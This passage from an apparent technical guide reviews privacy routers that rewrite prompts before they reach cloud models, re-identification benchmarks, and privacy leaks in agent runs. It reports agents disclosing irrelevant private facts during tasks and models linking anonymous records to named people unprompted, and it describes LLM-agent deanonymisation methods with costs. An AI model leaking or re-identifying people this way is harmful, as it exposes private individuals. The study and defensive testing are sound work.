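PUPA counts every listed identifier as something to hide, so its leak score can't show when a rewrite removes too much. Huang and colleagues built DelegateCI-Bench to measure both errors, using the need test from their version of contextual integrity. Each of its 3,167 samples has one set of labels for essential details, which the cloud model needs, and another for non-essential sensitive details. The 2,217 general samples are mostly synthetic, but 345 come from real WildChat requests. The 950 medical samples are exam questions with irrelevant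 personal details added.

They then trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, as a rewriter by reinforcement learning. The reward for a rewrite is

R = −1 if any non-essential detail survives

R = ρ^α × B otherwise

where ρ is the share of essential details kept and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, keeping a quarter of the essential details already earns 0.5, so the model gets a useful signal early in training. B penalises padding. It equals 1 up to a target length and then falls as exp(1 − length/target), so a prompt twice as long as the target keeps only 37% of its reward. A single leak costs everything, so the model can't trade a leak for a better answer as P3Defer can.

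In the table, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answers, except in the first two rows, where GPT-4o did. PUFT is another prompt-based rewriter. For the general samples, utility is the share of answers that a judge rated at least equal to GPT-4o's answer to the full request. For the medical samples, it is the share of correct answers.

| Method | General: samples that leaked | General: utility | Medical: samples that leaked | Medical: utility |
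|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full request | Unprotected | 100.0% | Unprotected | 79.5% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| Local model only | None | 87.2% | None | 60.7% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |

Presidio leaked in 89.6% of the general samples because most of what needed hiding in those samples, such as family history or money worries, isn't on its list of types. On the medical samples, it leaked less than any other method that used the cloud. A type list can work very well when it covers the unneeded details.

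PAPILLON's average utility over the two groups was 70.7%, lower than the 74.0% from using the local model alone and sending nothing to the cloud, because its utility fell so far on the medical questions. It beat the local model when Huang and colleagues replaced Llama with either of two Qwen models. PAPILLON's leak rate of 3.0% per sample is also doubtful, since the paper gives a rate of 4.6% per item, and a rate per item is normally lower than a rate per sample.

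The trained rewriter has the best balance, but its 8.0% comes from an automatic measure that covers only the labelled details and close paraphrases of them. When GPT-4o-mini judged the rewrites more broadly, it found a privacy problem in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts and 76.4% of PAPILLON's. The most common problem was that the remaining details, in combination, could point to one person.

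Rewriters also add sensitive details that weren't in the original, which happened in about 7% of all rewrites. Given a medical question about a child who turned pale, one rewriter added that the child was playing with a pet Chihuahua. An invented detail doesn't reveal anything true, but it can change the answer, and the provider may store it as a fact about the user.

All of these results rely on older models. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1, and Huang and colleagues, although they published in 2026, used GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. *P2Skill* uses newer small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but still uses GPT-4o in the cloud. A current laptop model would probably write better prompts and would certainly need less help from the cloud model, so an owner should repeat the comparison with local-only answers before installing a rewriter.

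### Sending some sentences and keeping others

The system in *Privacy-R1*, also known as PrivacyPad, splits the request into sentences without rewriting them, and a small network sends each one to the local or the cloud model. The local model then combines the outputs. The network processes all the sentences together. This version scored 88.4% for quality on the paper's medical test, compared with 75.2% for one that processed each sentence alone.

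Its training reward is quality minus λ times the square of the share of private items leaked, with λ = 5. Turning a poor answer into a good one raises the reward by 1, which outweighs the penalty for leaking up to 45% of the private items (√(1/5)). Raising λ from 1 to 20 cut leakage from 15.5% to 1.2% and quality from 90.1% to 79.2%.

The paper reports that 16.2% of requests leaked more than four-fifths of their private items with an unsquared penalty, compared with 1.1% with a squared one. It says this is because squaring punishes large leaks more harshly, which can't be quite right, since for the same λ the squared penalty is smaller than the unsquared one for every partial leak. The squared penalty does rise faster once more than half the items have leaked, which may have helped training.

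The paper's local-only baseline on PUPA also looks wrong. For all four local models that Li and colleagues also tested, the baseline score is identical to the one they reported for PAPILLON before tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives 71.8%, but Li and colleagues measured 81.5% for the model on its own. The medical scores don't have this problem.

Filtering by whole sentences is too coarse for Maria's request. The sentence in which she asks for the letter also contains the word "chemotherapy", so the cloud model gets both or neither.

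### Splitting the job

The two models can also divide the work, with the cloud model planning and the local model handling the private material. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tests this on questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. The cloud model receives the question but not the document. It writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as "extract the total revenue for 2015". The local model carries out these instructions and discards the pieces that have no answer. The cloud model then combines the remaining results or requests another round.

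With Llama 8B on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud, Minions answered 70.9% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o reading whole documents got 72.4%, and Llama alone got 44.4%. Minions therefore kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of the cost. An earlier version, in which the two models only chatted, was much cheaper but less accurate, because small models have trouble following long documents and instructions with several parts.

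Narayan and colleagues wanted to save money and say that they don't address privacy. The document stays on the device, but the question and the extracted answers, with citations, go to the cloud. If Maria asked about a long treatment record, the provider would see only the few lines relevant to her question, which may well be the most private ones.

In *CoGenesis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the cloud model gets only the general part of a writing task and returns an outline, much like the sketch in *PRISM*. The local model fills in the outline using the user's profile, recent activities and earlier writing. GPT-4-turbo was both the judge and one of the models tested on a synthetic set of personal writing tasks. It scored 8.85 with the private material and 6.10 without it. A fine-tuned local model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 8.30 alone and 8.48 with the outline. It had scored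 6.88 before fine-tuning, so the training improved its score far more than the cloud model's outline did.

A second version of CoGenesis mixes the two models' predictions for each token:

p = w × p_local + (1 − w) × p_cloud

A small third model chooses the weight w. Only the local model receives the private material, but the cloud model needs the text written so far to predict the next token. As soon as the answer contains "chemotherapy", the cloud model receives that word too.

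### Hiding the purpose

A request can reveal a secret even after every name and number is removed. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority that asks how to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The cloud provider could guess from this request that an epidemic had begun.

The PriCon system disguises the problem as a different one with the same solution. For each type of supply, it draws a network with one layer per hospital. A point in the network stands for the number of units handed out so far, and a link to the next layer stands for giving the next hospital a certain number of units. The length of the link is the harm from that hospital's remaining shortage, weighted by its priority. The shortest path through the network is then the best way to share the supplies. PriCon then rewrites the problem as one about routing data between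 computers, and the local model translates the cloud model's method back into hospitals and supplies.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks that the local models couldn't solve reliably. They asked the cloud model to guess both the setting of each task and the operation, meaning the calculation or decision the user wanted:

| Method | Setting guessed first time | Operation guessed first time |
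|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% |
| Adding 20 decoy requests | 3–8% | 18–30% |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% |

Every method still solved all the tasks. PriCon used three to five times as many tokens as asking directly and took about seven rounds, compared with more than 35 rounds for the 20 decoys.

The result is impressive for planning and optimisation, although one of the three models treated as local was GPT-4o-mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers. A provider that knew its customers were using PriCon might also try harder to work out the real request behind the story. And as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't suit questions whose answer depends on the subject, such as how to use a particular medicine. If Maria's device asked for a letter about eight weeks of study leave instead, the letter would contain arguments for study leave.

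### What can carry a guarantee

Unlike the methods above, Preempt, a system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, has a proven limit on what the provider can learn about some values. It sorts private details into two kinds.

For names, phone numbers and account numbers, the cloud model usually needs only a value in the right format. Preempt uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The provider can't feasibly recover the original number without the key, while the device can recover it with the key alone and doesn't need a table of replacements.

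For ages and sums of money, the cloud model needs a value that is roughly right, so Preempt adds noise under a variant called metric differential privacy. For any two true values x and x′, the probabilities of a given output can differ by a factor of at most

e^(ε|x − x′|)

The device replaces the true value x with a value i, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2). With ε = 1, Maria's age of 43 is sent unchanged about 24% of the time and is within two years of the truth about 72% of the time. The probability of sending any given value differs by a factor of at most 2.7 between true ages of 43 and 44, so the provider can hardly tell them apart. Between 43 and 53 the factor can reach about 22,000, which is no protection. The noise is designed to hide her exact age while leaving her approximate age visible.

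If a request contains several such numbers, Preempt divides ε among them, so each gets more noise. When one number depends on another, as an annual salary does on a monthly one, the user can declare the link. Preempt then adds noise to one and calculates the other from the result, so the two stay consistent. On questions about company accounts, GPT-4o's median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2.

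The guarantee applies only to values that the detector finds, and in a test on story summaries the detector found 92% of the characters' names. It doesn't cover meaning, so "chemotherapy" and "school nurse" are sent unchanged. As described, the encryption always gives a name the same stand-in under the same key, so a provider can link Maria's requests unless the software varies another input.

The paper's main privacy theorem adds nothing to this. It limits an attacker's advantage to slightly more than e^(lε), where l is the largest difference between the numbers being compared. That limit is never less than 1, and the paper defines advantage so that it can't exceed 1. Any assurance comes from the encryption and the noise formula.

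Restoring the original details can also fail. Preempt can't remove the noise it added to a number, so a letter might give the wrong age for Maria. It may also "decrypt" a name that the cloud model introduced itself, unless it checks the reply against the original prompt. When *Veil-Then-Reveal* retested Preempt, it restored 72.9% of names and left 52.3% of prompts unchanged. Different names had received the same stand-in, which never happens with proper encryption, so the fault probably lies in how the software handles names. The retest was not independent, because *Veil-Then-Reveal* presents a competing system, which restored 99.9% of protected details.

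### Maria's request, rewritten two ways

With placeholders, the cloud model receives the filtered text from the detection step, plus an instruction to copy the tags exactly. The text still includes Maria's age, job, town and illness.

Rewritten by need, the request becomes:

> Write a short, polite letter from an employee to their manager, asking for eight weeks' leave for medical treatment. Sign it PERSON_1.

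Maria's request contains seven private details: her name, two numbers, age, job, town and illness. By the leak formula of Li and colleagues, the first version leaks four of the seven, or 57%, and the second leaks none if the judge doesn't count "medical treatment" as a mention of chemotherapy. If the list held only the three direct identifiers (her name and the two numbers), both versions would score 0%. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which details were on the list.

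The second version also changes "head teacher" to "manager". Maria's policy has no rule for the recipient of the letter, but "head teacher" would have revealed to the provider that she works at a school.

Restoring the first version takes only three replacements. To restore the second, the device has to put back Maria's name, address the letter to the head teacher, change "medical treatment" to "chemotherapy" if she wants that, and add her staff and phone numbers. Ordinary code should insert the name and numbers, because a small model might miscopy a digit. The local model can do the rest, and Maria should read the letter before she sends it.

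The router should also check the new prompt before it leaves the device. A text search for the seven details catches anything the local model copied by mistake, but not a paraphrase such as "cancer treatment" or an invented detail. To catch those, a second call to the local model should compare the new prompt with the original and list every fact about Maria that the new one contains. Here it should list only that she has a job, needs medical treatment, and wants eight weeks off.

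## Testing whether redacted text still identifies a person

A text search can confirm that Maria's name and numbers are gone from a rewritten prompt, but it can't show whether the remaining details fit anyone else. To find out, the router's operators have to estimate how many people those details fit, or try to identify the writer themselves.

### How harmless details combine

Krčo and colleagues cite computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's 2000 estimate that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. To see roughly why, suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents. Over 80 years there are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex (2 × 365 × 80), far more than there are residents. If every combination were equally likely, each resident would have an 84% chance of sharing theirs with nobody (e^(−10,000/58,400)).

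Habits can identify people in the same way. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings could identify a person in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the test with language models. They gave each model the records of 1,000 Netflix users and a few ratings from one of them, with some of the star ratings and dates altered. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method.

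Prompts don't come in neat columns like ratings and birth dates, so someone used to have to read the text and work out that "the day unit on Tuesdays" meant cancer treatment before any matching could begin. Language models can now do that reading. Ko and colleagues also tested one on web search histories that AOL had published without names in 2006. They discarded histories in which people had searched for themselves, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web search made 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

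### Counting the people who fit Maria's request

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Maria had named her town and the router had left it in. At most four school nurses work there, so k is at most 4, and her age probably reduces it to 1.

Now suppose the router masks the town. The country has 20,000 school nurses, 3% of them are 43, and 0.5% of those are having chemotherapy:

k = 20,000 × 0.03 × 0.005 = 3

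That is still below five, the minimum in the UK standard for health data. Removing one more detail makes a large difference:

| Details left in the text | People who fit |
|---|---|
| School nurse, named town | At most 4 |
| School nurse, aged 43, chemotherapy | 3 |
| School nurse, chemotherapy | 100 |
| School nurse, aged 43 | 600 |

The placeholder version of Maria's request also keeps the size of her town. If 2% of school nurses work in towns of about 6,000 people, the expected number who fit the description drops from 3 to 0.06. Since we already know Maria fits, there is only about a 6% chance that anyone else does.

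To name the three people counted by a k of 3, a reader would need a list of the country's school nurses with their ages, and would have to know which of them were having chemotherapy. Hardly anyone has that information. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about k = 1. It means that someone who knows a person matching the description, and knows about the circumstances described, could identify the writer, not that everyone on the internet could.

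A colleague who knows the local school nurses can recognise Maria from just her job, age and town, and then learns about the chemotherapy. The team should therefore calculate k separately for each likely observer. It should use only the details that the observer already knows or could look up, because the others are what the observer would learn from the text.

### Estimating k from free text

Multiplying percentages gives the right answer only if each one applies to the people who fit all the earlier details. The 0.5% in Maria's case must be the share of 43-year-old school nurses who are having chemotherapy, not the share of the whole population. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a writer who is autistic and has social anxiety. A language model used the general population's 10% rate of social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50%, so its estimate of k was five times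 too low.

The BRANCH method has a language model list the personal details in a text and order them so that the needed statistics are likely to exist. For example, it is easier to find the share of technology workers who are women than the share of women who work in technology. The model then identifies which earlier details each new one depends on, which produces a Bayesian network. It estimates each percentage separately, and a program multiplies the percentages together and by the population.

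Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which human annotators had worked out k. With OpenAI's o3-mini, 73% of BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' figure, compared with 59% when the same model simply reasoned step by step. One step-by-step estimate was 2.5 million when the true answer was 1.

Running the estimate several times helps show how reliable it is. With GPT-4o, 86% of the estimates that stayed fairly stable over five runs were within the factor of five, but only 49% of the more variable ones were. BRANCH is therefore useful for flagging risky prompts, but a single low-risk estimate is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

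### Judging redaction tools by risk

RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues released in February 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to redaction tools. They drew 100 records from US census data, each with five details such as date of birth, state or occupation, and added an invented direct identifier to each. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript containing these details. Twelve tools each redacted the texts, and GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details from what remained.

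Krčo and colleagues set the risk of re-identification to 1 if the direct identifier was recovered. Otherwise, a statistical model used the recovered details to calculate the chance of picking the right person out of the US population. They counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five, which corresponds to fewer than five people fitting the details.

| Tool | Details written plainly | Details in non-standard forms | Details only implied |
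|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When details are written plainly, the tools remove most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk comes mainly from quasi-identifiers. Non-standard forms, such as slang, odd formatting and partly masked values, raise the average risk from 44% to 69%, largely because the older detectors miss direct identifiers written this way. The tools hardly reduce the risk from implied details. Azure has the lowest average risk, but it often removes harmless text too and, like any cloud detector, receives the text unredacted.

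These percentages would be lower for ordinary text, because Krčo and colleagues kept only records whose five details gave at least a 90% chance of identifying the right person. The differences between tools, and between plain and non-standard forms, are more informative.

Krčo and colleagues reject detector recall as the measure because it gives every detail the same weight. Suppose one tool misses Maria's age and the word "chemotherapy", and another misses her job and the name of her town. Their recall is the same because each misses two details, but thousands of people might fit the first text and at most four fit the second. A tool can score well on recall by reliably removing sex and home state while leaving in dates of birth.

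### Finding people with web search

RAT-Bench calculates risk from population statistics rather than by having anyone try to identify a real person. Several researchers have tried to identify real people from 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked people how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details before publication.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) focused on the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed specific published work. A language model with web search looked for publications that matched the projects described. Li checked its most confident answers by hand and found convincing matches for six of the 24 interviews. Some of the matched works were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the candidates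 to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Some interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. Anthropic told Li that the interviewees had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of those names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully confirm either result, because the interviewees' identities are not public.

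To get verifiable results, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

They also ran larger experiments without web search, in which language models compared two fixed sets of profiles. In one, the models tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each person's text, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and stronger models chose a match or declined to answer. With the threshold for accepting a match set so that 99% of matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. An adaptation of the older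 Netflix method found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Clues to a person's identity therefore add up as they write more, including over many separate chatbot sessions.

### AgentDoxx and the limits of masking names

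AgentDoxx, released in October 2026, is a test set of interviews whose subjects are known. Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects.

Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest combinations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence. An attacker with thousands of texts could therefore ignore the doubtful answers.

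Wen and Li then tested whether redaction would have helped by using Presidio to mask names, places and other entities in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attackers had already identified. After masking, 85.3% of the interviews were still identified by at least one attacker. Kimi K3 alone also identified 85.3%, so if both figures are right, the other 11 attackers identified none that it missed. The attackers' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%.

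The 85.3% applies to people who were already identifiable, not to redacted text in general, but it shows how little masking helped them. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, while the identifying clues were in ordinary phrases, such as someone's role mentioned next to a project and the years it took.

### Writing style as a clue

A text's style can also identify its author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines a language model with stylometry, the measurement of features such as sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary. Zhang and Zhang tested the combined method on news articles.

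When the system had one suspected author and 500 samples of that person's writing, it distinguished the suspect's articles from other people's with an F1 score of 0.827, which fell to 0.674 with ten samples. Finding an unknown author was much harder. Even with a prepared database of journalists, the system's first guess was right only 7.8% of the time, and it never succeeded when it had to find candidates through web search.

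Writing style is therefore more useful for confirming a suspected author than for identifying an unknown one. A colleague who has years of Maria's emails and suspects that she wrote a particular prompt has a better chance of identifying her than someone with no suspect in mind, although a short prompt contains much less evidence than a news article.

An ordinary paraphrase by a language model reduced the score for a known suspect only from 0.827 to 0.762. Rewriting the articles to change the features that had identified the author reduced it to 0.561, which Zhang and Zhang describe as close to chance. Placeholders leave Maria's sentences as she wrote them. A new prompt written by the local model should hide her style better than a paraphrase does, but Zhang and Zhang didn't test that.

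### Would anyone search for Maria?

The researchers largely agree with the objection that the people in these experiments were easy to find. Lermen and colleagues say their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the population.

The best available figure for a less selected group comes from Wen and Li, who searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since they couldn't check every candidate. But an interview contains far more about a person's work than most requests do, so a stranger with web search would probably identify the writer of an ordinary redacted paragraph much less often. The risk falls mostly on people who have rare jobs or published work, or who paste in long documents.

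Whether redacted text identifies a person also depends heavily on what the observer knows. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small language model guess the masked details in 127 European court cases. With court summaries, legal reports and similar material, it recovered about 15% of them. When it could search a collection that included the original judgments, it recovered 57%. A low success rate for strangers is therefore weak evidence that the person's colleagues would also fail to identify them.

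Another objection is that a provider has no reason to search, because it often knows its customer from the account and would risk its business by investigating users. This is a good argument about the provider, at least when customers write about themselves. It is weaker when they write about somebody else, such as the pupil who confided in Maria, and it doesn't apply to a thief who obtains the logs.

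Such a thief wouldn't need a particular target. At Li's upper price of 50 cents an attempt, searching for all 1,250 interviewees would cost $625, or about $15 for each of the 43 people found. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct.

A model can identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models an ordinary analysis task and two sets of records, one anonymous and one with names. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. This matters most for an agent that can read both a redacted file and a staff directory. A model that receives only Maria's prompt has no second set of records to compare it with.

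For most short requests, removing direct identifiers and obvious quasi-identifiers protects people reasonably well from being identified by strangers. It protects them much less if they are unusual or if the likely reader already knows them.

### Rewriting against an attacker

One defence is to run the attack as part of the redaction. In adversarial anonymisation, which Staab and colleagues published in 2025, a language model guesses personal attributes from the text, and the system rewrites the text to prevent those guesses. It repeats both steps for several rounds.

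Krčo and colleagues found that redacting a given list of attributes works very well if the owner knows exactly what to protect. With the full list of attributes in RAT-Bench, the share of people re-identified fell to 2% when details were written plainly and 18% when they were written in non-standard forms. These shares were 44% and 64% with a random third of the list, and 56% and 84% with Presidio's standard list, which was worse than Presidio's own results.

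AURA, described in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026), tries to identify which attributes need protecting in each text. It starts with eight standard ones, such as age, location and occupation, and a model with web search adds whatever else might identify the writer. AURA finds the phrases to mask through rounds of guessing and rewriting, then proposes several replacements for them. It picks the version that reveals least and breaks ties by usefulness.

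They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews whose subjects the attack had already identified or narrowed to a small group. Three different models with web search then tried to identify the subjects from the rewritten interviews. The last column of the table shows how much of the useful information another model could still recover:

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
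| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier adversarial anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, attributes added for each text | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA offers the best balance here, but a privacy router can't use it unchanged because the step that adds attributes uses a model with web search. That step may send the original text, or queries based on it, off the device before AURA has removed anything. The version with eight attributes doesn't need that step and can run on a local model. With Qwen3.5-27B, attackers identified four to nine of the 53 people. None of these versions guarantees protection against a stronger attacker.

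Wen and Li tried a defence better suited to a laptop, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on records of successful attacks to learn which phrases had identified people. Redacting such phrases reduced the attackers' average success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for Presidio, and changed 2.6% of the text. The test interviews came from the same collection as the training ones, so the model may do worse on other kinds of text.

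They also replaced true details with plausible false ones, much as a surrogate does. This reduced average success to 34.2%, but at least one attacker still identified 99 of the 143 people. Several models treated the false details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest. Replacing one fact with a surrogate therefore gives little protection if the surrounding facts still point to the same person.

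### When k becomes the goal

If a router can estimate k, it could also try to write prompts with a high k. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* tests this idea with PAPILLON, the delegation system from the previous section. The researchers collected PUPA-SD, a set of 166 real chatbot requests in which people described themselves. An optimiser then adjusted PAPILLON's instructions, rewarding good answers, well-formed prompts and a high k.

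They converted k to a score between 0 and 1:

score = log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

The 400 million is a rough count of English speakers. On this scale, k = 3 scores about 0.06 and k = 1,000 about 0.35. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 3 to 1,000 people raises the score much more than going from 100 million to 200 million.

The researchers then measured the share of listed private items that leaked on PUPA's test requests:

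| Local model | Leaked before | Leaked after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.1% | 66.5% |

Leakage rose for four of the six models, probably because the optimisation didn't penalise it. The k scores also barely changed. When the estimator has too little information, it defaults to the full 400 million people, so a prompt can get a high score because the estimate failed. The paper suggests that answer quality therefore drove most of the optimisation. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen 2.5 7B leaked far more and gave worse answers after optimisation.

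An owner who uses k this way should keep a strict penalty for leaked identifiers, like the one in the rewriter that Huang and colleagues trained. The estimator should return "unknown" when it lacks statistics, and the router should treat that as a reason for caution.

### A test for a team's own redacted text

A team can combine these methods to test its router before people rely on it:

1. **Collect prompts from volunteers.** Gather at least 150 prompts in exactly the form the router would send them. Include long documents, every language the users write in, and people with unusual jobs. Store the writers' names separately, because without them nobody can tell a correct identification from a plausible mistake.

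2. **Describe the observers.** For a school, these might be the provider, a colleague with access to the gateway, and a stranger with web search. List what each already knows or could look up, including the name on the account.

3. **Search for direct identifiers.** Look for partial values, odd spacing and numbers written as words as well as exact matches. A prompt fails if even one identifier remains.

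4. **Estimate k for each observer.** Repeat each estimate five times. Since many estimates are wrong by up to a factor of five, ask for an estimated k of at least 25 if the aim is a true k of 5. A person should review any prompt whose estimates vary widely.

5. **Try to identify the writers.** Use several language models and some human volunteers, including people who know the writers. UK regulators call a similar exercise a motivated intruder test, and according to Krčo and colleagues, their guidance now requires testers to consider language models. Use cloud models and web search only on prompts whose writers have agreed to it, since both send information outside the organisation.

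6. **Test the original prompts too.** If nobody can identify a writer even from the original, that prompt gives no evidence that the redaction works. Report the failure rate for all prompts, and again for those whose writers were identifiable before redaction.

7. **Count the failures.** A prompt fails if any attacker names the writer or narrows the field to fewer than five people. Record wrong names as well, because they can harm somebody who had nothing to do with the text. By the 3/n rule used for detectors, no failures among 150 prompts would put the true rate for similar prompts and attackers below about 2%.

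8. **Fix the cause and test again.** Find the phrases that gave each writer away, make them more general, and check that the cloud model can still do the task. Then use new prompts for the next round. Repeat the test when the router changes or much stronger models appear.

The placeholder version of Maria's request would fail at the fourth step, because a colleague who knows the local nurses would narrow it to one person (k = 1). The version rewritten by need mentions only an employee, a manager, medical treatment and eight weeks of leave, so it fits many thousands of people. But if the request goes through an account in the school's name, the writer is probably one of about 40 employees. A colleague who reads it and later sees that only one of them is away for eight weeks will know Maria wrote it.

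## Controlling what an agent's tools send and return

So far, Maria's request has been a single prompt that the router could check once before it left the device. An agent works in many steps, so private text can enter long after the router has checked her message, and some of it can leave the device without passing through the cloud model.

### One run, step by step

Suppose Maria gives an agent on her laptop this task:

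> Please email my head teacher to ask for eight weeks' leave from the date in the hospital's letter. Check first whether the school wants a form.

A cloud model does the planning. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how such a run usually works. The model can't run a tool itself. It writes a request for one, and the program around it carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation history. The program then sends the whole history back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Maria's run might go like this:

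| Step | What happens | Who receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The program sends Maria's request to the model | Cloud provider |
| Plan | The model decides to find the letter, then look for a form | Cloud provider |
| Tool call | The agent searches her mailbox for "hospital letter" | Email provider |
| Tool output | The mailbox returns a letter with her date of birth, patient number and chemotherapy dates | Her laptop |
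| Next model call | The program adds the letter to the history and sends everything | Cloud provider |
| Second tool call | The agent searches the web for "leave form school nurse chemotherapy" | Search company |
| Final action | The agent emails the head teacher | Head teacher |
| Trace log | The program records every step | Anyone with access to the log |

A filter on the user's message detects almost nothing sensitive here, because the message contains no name, number or diagnosis. The letter arrives later, as a tool output. Unless the router also checks tool outputs, the next model call sends the letter to the provider, and so does every later call.

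*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Perplexity's agent uses a local model for confidential steps. Doing the same here would keep the letter from the provider, but it wouldn't protect the web search, because the search company receives the words "school nurse chemotherapy" whichever model wrote them. Similarly, the operator of a website receives anything an agent types into a form there.

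### Leaks in the final action

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *PrivacyLens*, an early test of what agents disclose when nobody is attacking them. They collected 493 improper flows of information from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and a survey, and described each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story and then into an agent run with simulated email, calendar and notes. In one case, John asks for help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows he is talking to other companies about a job.

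Shao and colleagues removed the last action from each run and had nine models write a replacement. A smaller model then judged whether a reader could infer the private fact from the replacement. GPT-4 leaked it in 26% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 38%. The tests were designed as worst cases, with vague instructions and tools that always returned the private fact, so ordinary use should produce fewer leaks.

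*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or note in which only some of the information was relevant. For example, one agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned that someone named Rachel would soon be away. The agent approved the code and mentioned Rachel's absence in its comment.

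GPT-4o leaked irrelevant information in 36% of the tasks, GPT-4o mini in 46%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. Leaks were most common when the agent had to write at length. At least one of the agents leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

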